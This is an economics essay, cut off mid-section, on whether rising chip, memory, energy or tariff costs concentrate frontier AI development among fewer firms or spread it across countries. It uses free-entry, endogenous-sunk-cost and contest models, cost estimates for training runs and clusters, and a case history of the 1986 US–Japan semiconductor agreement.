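# Do Hardware Cost Shocks Concentrate or Disperse Frontier AI Development?

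## What frontier training costs, and what counts as concentration or dispersion

Frontier AI training means building AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. A model is a very large set of numbers, which thousands of specialised chips adjust over weeks or months as they process text, images, code and practice problems. Few organisations do this. The main frontier developers in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In China, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and several others are some months behind.

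Frontier AI developers all depend on compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs models, and a few firms in a few countries supply most of it. A tariff on chips, a factory shutdown, or a war that raises gas and electricity prices can cause a cost shock, meaning a sudden rise in the price of an input or a sudden shortage of it. Such a shock might leave only the richest developers able to continue. It might also push training towards countries where hardware or power remains cheap. Both can happen at once, because how many organisations train models and where they train them are separate questions.

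### What a developer pays for

The main purchase is the accelerator, a chip built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Each accelerator has stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle, and the server around it also contains ordinary working memory (DRAM). The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *The finances of AI* that HBM made up 63 per cent of an AI chip's component costs in May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024.

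Manufacturers mount accelerators in servers and servers in racks. One common rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors. Fast networking joins the racks into a cluster, which can work on one model as a single machine. The cluster needs a building, a grid connection, backup power and cooling. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an article on estimates by analysts at the broker Bernstein, puts mechanical and electrical systems at close to one-third of total spending on a site, including about 6 per cent for generators and turbines and about 5 per cent for transformers.

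Much of the hardware in American data centres is imported. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, traces the supply chain. American companies design most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea fabricate most of them, and server makers assemble the machines in Asia, the United States and Mexico. US server imports in the first nine months of 2025 were almost double those of a year earlier, and came largely from Mexico and Vietnam.

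### The price of a training run

The standard history of training costs is by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, who estimated the cost of 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release. Chips outlast any one run, so the estimate charges a run only with the value that the hardware loses while the run occupies it. The formula is roughly

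cost of the run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which better chips make the old ones obsolete. Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips, each worth $30,000, for 90 days. The run costs about $24 million by this method, although the chips cost $300 million to buy.

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the training run for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, and that the hardware cost $800 million to buy. The $40 million figure applies to a developer that will keep its chips busy for years, while a newcomer without chips faces the $800 million. Economic models that predict which firms enter and leave a market depend largely on costs of the second kind, which a firm must commit to before it has any customers.

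Frontier training costs rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. On that trend, the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the cost of the leading edge grows two to three and a half times a year, but it cites the same study, so its figure is not an independent estimate.

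Cottier and colleagues also broke down the full development costs of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Computing hardware accounted for 47 to 64 per cent, research staff (including their equity) for 29 to 49 per cent, and energy for only 2 to 6 per cent. Of the hardware and energy cost of a final training run alone, accelerators averaged 44 per cent, the rest of the server 29, networking between servers 17 and energy 9.

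Since GPT-4, the cost of the most expensive training run has grown more slowly than the trend of 2.4 times a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost through July 2026 using Epoch AI's database, and shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Tenfold in a little over three years is about a doubling each year, while the trend would have given more than eighteenfold. The shortfall may be partly an artefact, since the chart can include only runs whose size outsiders have estimated.

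A second reason for caution is that the final run is a small part of research spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates its share at about 10 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, or some $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took 12 and 23 per cent. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide error bars, but at all three most of the money went on other work, so a developer that can afford a final run cannot necessarily afford the research it depends on.

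Annual budgets therefore better reflect the cost of staying at the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals also cover serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

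### What a large cluster costs

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators is a useful unit for comparing prices. Carpinelli and colleagues put the cost of a 72-GPU rack at about $4.5 million, including land, buildings, electrical systems and cooling. The rack itself accounts for about two-thirds of that. A hundred thousand accelerators fill about 1,390 racks, so the cluster costs about $6.3 billion, including $4.2 billion for the racks. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* gives a somewhat lower hardware cost of just over $5.6 billion for nearly 2,200 racks, or about $3.5 billion for 1,390.

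The largest sites now go well beyond this. Epoch AI models a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment, which costs $38 billion up front, or about $8.5 billion a year with that capital spread over its working life. Servers make up 60 per cent of the yearly cost. The model's electricity assumptions (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71 per cent utilisation and a 14 per cent overhead for cooling and losses) imply a cost of about $590 million a year, or 7 per cent. A 10 per cent rise in server prices would therefore raise the yearly cost of the site by about 6 per cent, while electricity prices would have to rise by more than 80 per cent to have the same effect.

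The annual figure depends heavily on how long the computing equipment is assumed to last. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and about $7 billion if it lasts seven. When hardware is expensive, an owner can therefore save a lot by keeping old chips in service, but will run behind rivals who replace theirs.

### Buying and renting

A developer doesn't have to own any of this. Cloud companies build data centres and rent out the capacity, by the hour or under negotiated contracts with a minimum spend. The largest, called hyperscalers, are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Meta is also large enough to count as one, but it builds mostly for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

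At list prices, renting hardware for a year costs more than buying it and running it for a year. Carpinelli and colleagues found annual rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million for a rack that costs $4.5 million to deploy and about $0.2 million a year to run. For 100,000 accelerators, the rent is $9 billion to $14 billion a year. However, large customers seldom pay list prices. Cottier and colleagues' estimates of training run costs were about twice as high when based on public cloud prices as when based on hardware prices, and they considered the cloud figures overestimates for developers with private agreements. Renters also avoid raising billions in advance, finding a site with power, and bearing the loss when a better chip arrives.

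Contract length matters as much as whether a developer owns or rents its compute. When Anthropic updated its share-sale prospectus in November 2026, it reported $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of its total. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company named this capacity and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for charitable donations as the main reasons it went from a $974 million operating profit to a loss. Anthropic told investors that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, links that premium to the company's rush for long contracts. By then, Anthropic had signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly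 for compute and infrastructure.

Developers that rent compute also depend on their suppliers. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as the company's main suppliers, with SpaceX as a newer one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also invest in Anthropic, buy its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". In response, Anthropic leases dedicated sites for which partners find the land and power, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. In practice these leases resemble ownership, since the developer has the capacity for years and cannot easily stop paying for it.

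### Three measures that can disagree

"Concentration" in this subject can refer to three different quantities.

Developer concentration is how few organisations train frontier models, which depends on where the frontier ends. Cottier and colleagues' rule, the ten most compute-intensive models at release, suits a cost trend but misses firms that drop out, because there are always ten models. Counting developers requires a threshold that firms can fail to meet, such as a training run at least a tenth the size of the largest. A count also does not reflect differences in size. Epoch AI estimates compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same combined peak speed. Its median estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Economists often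 summarise such a list by squaring each firm's share, adding the squares and dividing one by the sum. The result here is about 4.5, so compute was about as concentrated as it would be among four or five equal firms. If one firm held 80 per cent and the others 5 per cent each, the result would be about 1.5, although the count would still be five.

Ownership concentration is how few organisations own the compute, regardless of who uses it. Epoch AI's ownership data lists chips rented by a laboratory under the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear, while Google's total includes chips it rents to rivals. Hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute.

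Geographic dispersion is the spread of training sites over more places. Ownership figures are a poor measure of it because American hyperscalers commonly build abroad. Epoch AI found that 13 large American sites held about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute in late 2025. Power limits the choice of location. Thirty gigawatts of AI data centres would take about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, though any of the three could host a few gigawatt-sized sites. Developers can also spread a single run across clusters in different places, which Epoch AI names as one way to keep scaling.

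The measures can give different results. In a hypothetical industry, four developers each own a cluster, all in the same country, and then hardware prices rise.

| Outcome | Developers | Owners of compute | Countries with training sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| One developer buys out the rest and trains in five countries to avoid a tariff at home | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| All four sell their chips to one cloud company to raise cash, and rent them back | 4 | 1 | 1 |
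| Two developers quit; the other two rent from six small cloud companies in three countries | 2 | 6 | 3 |

The second row counts as dispersion if we consider only geography, and the number of laboratories does not change in the third.

### Kinds of shock

The most important question about a cost shock is who pays. A uniform shock raises every developer's costs by the same proportion, while a selective one raises costs more for some developers or countries. Shocks are almost never exactly uniform, because developers divide their spending differently. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending puts compute at about 70 per cent of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, 61 per cent of Z.ai's and 57 per cent of MiniMax's. If compute became 20 per cent more expensive for all three, their total costs would rise by about 14, 12 and 11 per cent, which is close enough to call uniform. Contracts make a much larger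 difference, because a developer whose price is fixed for five years may not be affected by a rise that a short-term renter pays within the quarter.

Shocks also differ in whether buyers can still get hardware by paying more. If only the price rises, anyone with enough capital can still buy, but under rationing, suppliers allocate scarce hardware by contract, size or priority, and even a rich newcomer may be unable to buy at any reasonable price. Rationing therefore tends to favour incumbents and the hyperscalers, which order the most and own the capacity that others rent.

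How much the duration of a shock matters depends on how fast the industry moves. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate that more than triples it in a year. A twelve-month shortage would be brief for a steelmaker, but a frontier developer that bought nothing for twelve months would be left with a fleet built for the previous generation of models.

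A tariff on servers raises their price based on where they are imported, regardless of the buyer's nationality. An American company can therefore avoid an American tariff by building in another country, while a foreign company building in Texas pays it. Even a moderate rate matters because servers are the largest cost and the United States imports so many of them. Exemptions for particular buyers would make the tariff selective by developer as well as by location. How long the tariff lasts depends on politics, and a company that expects repeal may wait to buy.

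Supply disruptions, such as the loss of a memory factory or a closed shipping lane, usually bring rationing along with higher prices. At first they affect every country that buys from the same few plants, but rationing soon makes the effect depend on each buyer's size and contracts. How long they last depends on how quickly anyone can replace the lost capacity, and Carpinelli and colleagues note that a leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs know-how that rivals find hard to copy.

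An energy spike is a price rise confined to the regions that burn the fuel that has become more expensive. Electricity is a small part of the bill, so even a doubling of its price adds only about 7 per cent to the yearly cost of Epoch AI's model site. That alone is too little to drive out a developer that can pay for the chips, but it can decide the choice between two otherwise similar locations. Access to power is separate from its price, and a developer faces rationing where the grid has no gigawatt to spare. If expensive or missing fuel stops a chip factory, the energy shock becomes a supply disruption that affects developers everywhere.

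## What economic models predict when compute becomes dearer

Economic models of how many firms a market can support differ in what they predict a rise in the price of compute would do to frontier AI. In the simplest model, a developer drops out. In others, every developer stays and trains a smaller AI model, or the only developer to leave is one that already paid a higher price for compute than its rivals. The predictions differ mostly because the models make different assumptions about whether developers choose how much to spend and whether they all face the same price.

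### Free entry with a fixed cost

In the simplest model, a developer must spend a fixed sum, F, to reach the frontier before it has anything to sell. Customers spend a total of S on frontier models while those models are current. Firms enter until the next one would make a loss. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* (Román, 2010) derives this stopping point in four steps.

1. Customers spend S whatever the price, so the price of a unit equals S divided by the total output of all firms.
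2. Each of N identical firms chooses the output that maximises its own profit, given what the others produce. If a unit costs c to supply, each firm produces S(N − 1)/(cN²) units and the price settles at cN/(N − 1).
3. The margin on a unit is then c/(N − 1). Multiplying it by a firm's output leaves each firm S/N², out of which it must cover F.
4. Entry stops where S/N² = F, so N = √(S/F).

With S = $100 billion and F = $4 billion, the market supports five developers, each earning $4 billion and just breaking even. If F rises 25 per cent to $5 billion, the formula gives 4.47, so four developers remain. Each now earns $6.25 billion and makes a profit of $1.25 billion, so the survivors are better off than before the shock. Because of the square root, the number of firms falls more slowly than the cost rises. F would have to pass $11.1 billion, nearly three times its original level, before only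 two developers were left.

The example starts with developers that have no profit to spare. Ellison (2022) pointed out in an MIT lecture on entry that the number of firms doesn't respond to small changes in the entry cost, then drops by one when the cost crosses a threshold. A $100 billion market has five developers at any entry cost F between $2.8 billion and $4 billion. If F had started at $3 billion, a 25 per cent rise would have taken it to $3.75 billion and all five would have stayed.

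The formula also describes firms that have not yet spent F. A developer that already owns its chips can't get the money back by leaving, so it will keep selling as long as revenue covers its running costs. A price rise therefore drives developers out when they need to buy the next generation of hardware. Frontier developers face that purchase often because the largest sites grow so quickly.

Developers use compute to serve customers as well as to train models, so a hardware shock raises the running cost c along with the entry cost F. In Román's version, c cancels out of S/N² because customers spend the same total at any price. Polo's *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2016) uses a version in which customers buy less as the price rises, and each firm's profit is proportional to the square of the gap between c and the highest price anyone would pay. If that highest price is 10 and c rises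 from 2 to 2.5, profit falls by about 12 per cent. The shock then raises the entry cost and also reduces the profit available to cover it.

The effect of a cost shock also depends on how firms compete on price. Bokhari (2021), in *Entry and Deterrence*, considers the extreme case, where two firms sell identical products and undercut each other until price equals marginal cost. Neither recovers its entry cost, so even a tiny F leaves room for only one firm, and a moderate shock doesn't change that number. If products differ and each customer prefers the closest match, the square-root rule applies again.

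Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, apply the fixed-cost argument to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. Training is expensive and serving one more customer is cheap, so a developer's average cost falls as it grows. First movers also have advantages, and compute, data and talent are scarce. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, where open models such as Meta's LLaMA were already multiplying. They advised regulators to keep the frontier market open to new entrants, to watch for leading developers extending their power into products that use their models, and to consider treating the leaders somewhat like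 public utilities.

In the free-entry formula, a second developer breaks even as long as F is no more than a quarter of S, so a $100 billion market becomes a monopoly only if F exceeds $25 billion. Five American developers were still training frontier models in late 2026, so the tendency toward monopoly has not yet produced one. A developer that a shock pushes off the frontier can stay in business by training smaller models for the more competitive market behind it. Vipra and Korinek thought the market for foundation models might eventually take in the whole economy. But a larger S makes room for more firms in the formula, so a growing market stays concentrated only if F grows with it.

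### When developers choose how much to spend

Beer is a simple case of a market that grows without gaining many firms. The United States has about 32 times Portugal's population, so by the square-root rule it should have five to six times as many brewers. But Bokhari counts three main producers in the United States and two in Portugal.

Sutton (2007), in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (first published in 1991), explains such cases through endogenous sunk costs, which are unrecoverable spending whose size firms choose in order to outdo rivals. Advertising and research are the usual examples. Spending on a frontier training run is another, since developers choose the size of the run and a larger one generally produces a model that customers prefer.

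Suppose each developer chooses a quality u for its model, and customers buy whichever model offers the most quality per dollar. Reaching quality u costs a·u^γ, where a is the price of compute and u^γ is the amount of compute required. Returns diminish faster when γ is higher. Doubling quality takes 4 times the compute if γ = 2 and 16 times if γ = 4. Deriving the number of developers takes four steps.

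1. If N − 1 rivals all have quality v and one developer has quality u, that developer earns S·[1 − (N − 1)/(1 + (N − 1)u/v)]² before training costs. When u = v this is S/N², as in the free-entry model.
2. Starting from u = v, a little more quality raises earnings at the rate 2S(N − 1)²/(N³u).
3. A little more quality also raises the training bill, at the rate γ·a·u^(γ−1). A developer stops adding quality where the two rates are equal. Multiplying both by u gives 2S(N − 1)²/N³ = γ·a·u^γ. Since a·u^γ is the whole training bill F, this means F = (2S/γ)(N − 1)²/N³.
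4. Firms enter until F = S/N². Putting the two expressions for F together gives (N − 1)²/N = γ/2, or

N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2

In this model, the number of developers doesn't depend on the size of the market or the price of compute. A larger market makes developers spend more on training, which uses up the revenue that would have supported another firm. When compute becomes more expensive, all developers buy less, so none falls behind.

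The equation gives N = 2.62 with γ = 2, so the market supports two developers. With γ = 4 it gives N = 3.73, so the market supports three. In a $100 billion market with γ = 4, each of the three earns $11.1 billion and spends $7.4 billion on training. If compute becomes 25 per cent more expensive, each still spends $7.4 billion but gets 20 per cent less compute, and quality falls by about 5 per cent, compared with about 11 per cent when γ = 2. A uniform shock therefore shrinks training runs without changing the number of developers.

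Five developers can break even only if γ is at least 6.4, meaning it would take about 84 times the compute to double the price customers will pay. It is hard to check whether γ is that high for AI, because "quality" in the model is willingness to pay, which benchmark scores don't directly measure.

### When the price of compute does not cancel

The cancellation fails if developers also face an entry cost that they can't scale down, such as a minimum cluster for experiments. In the example with γ = 4, each of the three developers has $3.7 billion left after paying for training. All three can afford a minimum cluster that costs $3 billion, but if its price rises by 25 per cent to $3.75 billion, it exceeds what each has left, and only two developers remain. The entry cost matters less as the market grows, so Sutton's result is most reliable for a very large market.

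In a small market, developers may not escalate their spending on quality at all. Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, describe a case with γ = 2 in which firms stay at the minimum quality until the market reaches a size of about 1,000. The number of firms grows to about three by that point, then slowly falls as they begin to compete on quality. Raising every fixed cost by 25 per cent has the same effect on the number of firms as cutting the market by a fifth. In this example, a market of 2,000 would then have as many firms as a market of 1,600, which is slightly more than before (2.92 instead of 2.85, before rounding). More expensive compute would therefore weaken the spending race a little and make entry easier. Román shows that the effect reverses when the basic entry cost is high relative to the cost of quality.

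The equation also assumes that each developer benefits only from its own spending. *Managing Spillovers* (Senyuta and Žigić, 2012) adds a parameter β, the fraction of each firm's quality improvement that leaks to its rivals through reverse engineering, staff who change jobs, or shared suppliers. If β exceeds 2/(2 + γ), the limit on the number of firms disappears. With γ = 4, that happens when more than a third of each improvement leaks. Even at β = 0.2, the market has room for seven developers, compared with three when nothing leaks. But the limit can return if firms can pay to protect their research, because larger leaks give them more reason to do so. In this model, secrecy affects the number of developers more than the price of compute does.

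Ellison, drawing on the work of Shaked and Sutton, explains that the number of firms that can survive also depends on customers' needs. If everyone would choose the best product when all products sold at cost, only a few firms can survive, however low the entry cost. If better products cost much more to supply, and some customers need them less than others, firms can specialise and many can survive. Frontier AI has features of both cases. The second applies where a customer with simple tasks may prefer a cheap model to the best one.

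### How well Sutton's theory has held up

Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, ran a broader test on American manufacturers of consumer and industrial goods. They separated markets where firms compete heavily through advertising or research from other markets, and estimated the lowest level of concentration at each market size. That minimum was lower in markets without heavy advertising or research, and it fell faster there as markets grew. In relatively large markets, escalating spending blocked entry. They concluded that the evidence supports most of Sutton's predictions.

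Later studies mostly agree. Marín and Siotis, in *Innovation and Market Structure*, report strong support from the chemical industry, where they measured research spending for each narrowly defined market. Román studied thirteen kinds of shop in 198 small Chilean municipalities from 1994 to 2000. For most, concentration fell as local markets grew, but for supermarkets the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero in some tests. Román also mentions a study of Brazilian manufacturing that found no sign of endogenous sunk costs.

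These studies all compare markets of different sizes, and none follows an industry through a sudden rise in the price of an input. The prediction that such a rise does not change the number of firms therefore comes from the algebra and has much less direct support than the prediction about market size.

*The Decline and Fall of the European Film Industry* (Bakker 2003) describes how escalating spending on films changed both how many firms survived and where they were. At times before 1910, European companies supplied as much as 60 per cent of films in the United States. During the 1910s some American companies began to spend far more on each film. Fox's total spending on production rose from $92,000 in 1914 to about $4 million in 1917, adjusted for inflation. European companies were profitable overall but could not take part in the escalation, and eight surviving companies came to dominate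 the international business. Bakker attributes the escalation to the rapid growth of the American market, which made expensive films worth making. The First World War makes the cause of Europe's decline harder to isolate, although the European share had begun to fall around 1910. Because the escalation came from a growing market and not an outside cost shock, the case mainly shows that escalation can concentrate an industry in one country as well as in a few firms.

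### A contest between developers with different costs

In Sutton's equation every developer pays the same price. A contest model, usually named after Gordon Tullock, allows prices to differ. Suppose developers A, B and C compete for a prize worth V, such as the profits from having the best AI model of a generation. Each buys effort, mostly compute, and its chance of winning equals its share of the total effort.

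A developer that buys x units of effort at a unit cost of k, when the total is X, expects to make V·x/X − k·x. It does best when its share of the total is 1 − kX/V. The shares of all n developers must add up to one, which fixes X, and so

share = 1 − (n − 1) × own unit cost ÷ sum of all unit costs

If A and B pay 1 per unit and C pays 1.5, their unit costs sum to 3.5. A and B each have a share of 1 − 2/3.5, or 43 per cent, and C has 14 per cent. The table compares that starting point with several shocks.

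| Unit costs of A, B and C | Shares of A, B and C | Change in total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1.5 (before the shock) | 43%, 43%, 14% | none |
| 1.25, 1.25, 1.875 (all rise by 25%) | 43%, 43%, 14% | −20% |
| 1, 1, 1.875 (only C's rises by 25%) | 48%, 48%, 3% | −10% |
| 1, 1, 2 (only C's rises by a third) | 50%, 50%, 0% | −12.5% |
| 1.25, 1.25, 1.5 (only A's and B's rise by 25%) | 37.5%, 37.5%, 25% | −12.5% |

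A uniform shock reduces the total but leaves each firm's share unchanged, much as in Sutton's model. If only C's cost rises, C shrinks quickly and exits once its cost reaches 2. If only A's and B's costs rise, C gains share, so a tariff that hits the leaders but spares a smaller foreign rival would make the field more equal.

The weakest developer can survive a smaller cost disadvantage when it has more rivals. Against two rivals with a unit cost of 1, it can survive a cost of up to 2, but against four such rivals it must leave at 1.33. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 imply that the five leading American developers held about 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent of their combined compute. If a contest of this kind had produced those shares, the smallest developer, SpaceXAI, would have a unit cost only about 25 per cent higher than that of the largest, OpenAI, and a further 15 per cent rise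 for SpaceXAI alone would drive it out. This calculation illustrates how sensitive the model is to cost differences. It does not measure how close SpaceXAI is to leaving, because the real shares also depend on customer demand and company strategy.

C's expected profit is also small. In this contest a developer's expected profit is V times the square of its share, so if V is $100 billion, A and B each expect to make $18.4 billion and C only $2.04 billion. Suppose that taking part has a fixed cost of $2 billion. C can just cover it, but if a uniform shock raises the fixed cost by 25 per cent as well, C leaves while A and B are barely affected. The claim that uniform shocks don't change who competes therefore holds only if there is no fixed cost or every developer has ample profit to cover it.

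The number of firms also depends on how strongly a firm's share responds to its spending. Polo describes a contest between firms with equal costs in which a firm's share depends on its spending raised to a power e. If e = 1, the number of firms is √(V/F), as in the free-entry formula. If e is above 1, the number can't exceed e/(e − 1) however large the prize becomes, so there are at most five firms at e = 1.25, three at 1.5 and two at 2. If slightly more compute wins most of the customers, the industry will have few developers whether compute is cheap or expensive.

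Polo also surveys models in which several strong firms compete with a fringe of similar small firms that barely break even. If one strong firm's costs fall, it produces more and some small firms leave, while the other strong firms are unaffected. A tariff exemption for one leading AI developer could similarly drive out some smaller developers without affecting the other leaders.

### What a fixed budget can train

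Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, consider what a given budget can train, leaving profits aside. An investment buys an amount of compute that depends on the price and speed of hardware, and that compute produces a model whose performance depends on how efficient the algorithms are. Hardware and algorithms both improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the largest investors' models also improve. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors will tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

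A rise in hardware prices reverses both effects. If prices go up by 25 per cent, a model that cost $100 million in compute to train now costs $125 million, and a developer with $110 million can no longer train it. Every developer's budget, including the leader's, also buys 20 per cent less compute.

Whether a price rise reduces the number of frontier developers depends on the threshold for counting them. Suppose three developers train runs of 1,000, 400 and 105 units of compute, and the price rise cuts them to 800, 320 and 84. If a frontier run must use at least 100 units, the smallest developer drops out. If it must use at least a tenth as much as the largest run, all three still qualify. But if the leader raises its budget enough to keep its run at 1,000 units, the smallest run falls below a tenth of that and its developer drops out under this threshold too. Pilz and colleagues note that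 large investors have historically increased their spending on compute much faster than others, which makes this last case plausible.

A ceiling on useful performance can also work in the leader's favour. In the model, leaders approaching the ceiling gain little from more compute, which lets others catch up. But when compute becomes more expensive, a leader close to the ceiling loses little by training with less, while a smaller developer further below it loses more, so the gap between them widens.

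Better algorithms soon make up for a price rise of this size. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given result in image classification halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, better algorithms offset a 25 per cent rise in hardware prices in about three months and a doubling in nine. If progress in language models is similar, more expensive hardware delays access to a given capability but does not prevent it. The delay would be longer if leading developers kept new algorithms secret, and shorter if they released their trained models.

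### Finance and long-term contracts

Developers usually have to raise money before they buy hardware, and lenders don't offer them all the same terms. Paying off $10 billion of chips over five years costs about $2.4 billion a year at an interest rate of 6 per cent and $3.3 billion, or 1.4 times as much, at 20 per cent. This difference alone need not drive the weaker borrower out. Developer C leaves the contest when it pays twice as much as its rivals, and if hardware were the only cost, the weaker borrower's interest rate would have to reach about 40 per cent for that to happen. A 25 per cent rise in chip prices raises both borrowers' payments by 25 per cent, so the ratio between them stays the same.

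Limits on how much money a developer can raise have a larger effect. If investors will put at most $11 billion into a newcomer, it can buy the chips at $10 billion but not at $12.5 billion, while a rival that can borrow freely can buy them at either price. The same price increase for everyone then excludes the newcomer, even though its unit cost is the same as everyone else's. The free-entry model leaves this out because it assumes any firm with a profitable plan can raise the money.

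Fixed-price contracts also make a rise in the market price of compute affect some developers more than others. Suppose a unit of compute initially costs A and B 1 each and costs C 1.5. A and B have fixed prices for 80 per cent of their compute, C rents all of its compute at short notice, and the market price rises by 50 per cent. Without contracts, all three developers' costs would rise in proportion, and their shares of the contest would not change. With the contracts, the average cost rises to 1.1 for A and B and to 2.25 for C. C then leaves the contest, because it can stay only if its cost is less than the other two combined, or 2.2.

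The average is the wrong measure if A can easily resell its contracted compute. Every hour A uses for training is then an hour it could have sold at the new market price, so the real cost of using compute has risen as much for A as for C. The contract gives A a windfall but no reason to train more than before. The windfall still helps A if money is hard to raise, and A keeps its full advantage if the contract forbids resale or if there is no more compute to buy.

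Early commitments can also discourage rivals directly. Bokhari gives an example in which two identical firms choose how much capacity to build. If they choose at the same time, each builds 1/3 and earns 1/9, measured in units of the market. If one commits first, it builds 1/2 and earns 1/8, while the other builds 1/4 and earns 1/16. The second firm could cover an entry cost of up to 1/9 in the simultaneous game, but when its rival commits first, it stays out if that cost is above 1/16. A developer that signs for years of capacity before its rivals does something similar, as long as it can't back out of the deal, since rivals would have no reason to hold back if it could.

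### Where to build

When a shock affects only one country, developers can build elsewhere. Their incentive to do so depends on the share of total cost that the shock affects. In Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, servers account for 60 per cent of the yearly cost and electricity for about 7 per cent.

A 25 per cent duty on servers therefore adds 15 per cent to the yearly cost, or about $1.3 billion, if buyers pay all of it. Doubling the electricity price adds $0.6 billion. Other things being equal, a developer would choose a country with doubled electricity prices over one with the duty. Electricity would have to cost about 26 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what Epoch AI assumes, for the two sites to cost the same.

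If exemptions or domestic assembly leave less than about 46 per cent of the server bill subject to the duty, the doubled electricity price costs more than the duty. The comparison also depends on how long the hardware lasts, because an owner pays the duty once but pays for electricity every year. If chips last seven years instead of three, the duty adds less than half as much to the average annual cost.

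A duty affects only new hardware, so it mostly changes where developers put their next cluster. Expensive electricity raises the cost of running every cluster in the region, new or existing. It seldom justifies switching chips off, because even a doubled electricity bill of $1.2 billion a year is small compared with the servers' yearly cost of $5.1 billion, most of which the owner has already paid. Moving existing chips abroad takes time, during which they earn nothing.

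The duty's effect on the number of developers depends on which of them can build abroad. If all of them can do so at an extra cost of less than 15 per cent, they all do, and training sites spread across more countries while the number of developers stays the same. If only the largest can, because they already have sites, staff and power contracts in several countries, the smaller ones pay the full 15 per cent. In the five-developer contest, a 15 per cent cost rise for the weakest developer alone made it leave. The duty would then spread training sites across more countries and reduce the number of developers.

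## Case histories of earlier chip shocks

Economic models disagree about what a cost shock does, but five episodes between 1986 and 2023 show how companies responded when memory chips, screens, disk drives or other parts suddenly became expensive or scarce. The makers of a part and its buyers often fared very differently. Frontier developers are buyers, so they resemble the computer makers in these episodes more than the chipmakers.

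### The 1986 US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement

Japanese companies took over most of the American DRAM market in about a decade. According to the Cato Institute, the share held by US merchant producers, which make chips to sell to other companies, fell from 100 per cent in 1975 to 5 per cent in 1986. American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling below fair value, and the two governments settled the dispute in July 1986. Under the terms described in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996), the US Commerce Department would calculate a minimum price for each Japanese exporter every quarter from its reported costs, and Japan would prevent sales below it. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, did this by pressing companies to export less, and in February 1987 it urged them to cut output by 10 per cent.

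The first minimum prices were based on old data, and by late September 1986 the US price of a 256K DRAM, a standard memory chip of the day, had almost doubled. The next quarter's minimum was lower, but the chip's price then rose 59 per cent, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, although memory prices usually fell sharply after a chip's introduction. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a boom in computer demand, together with the production cuts, which had by then held back investment in new capacity.

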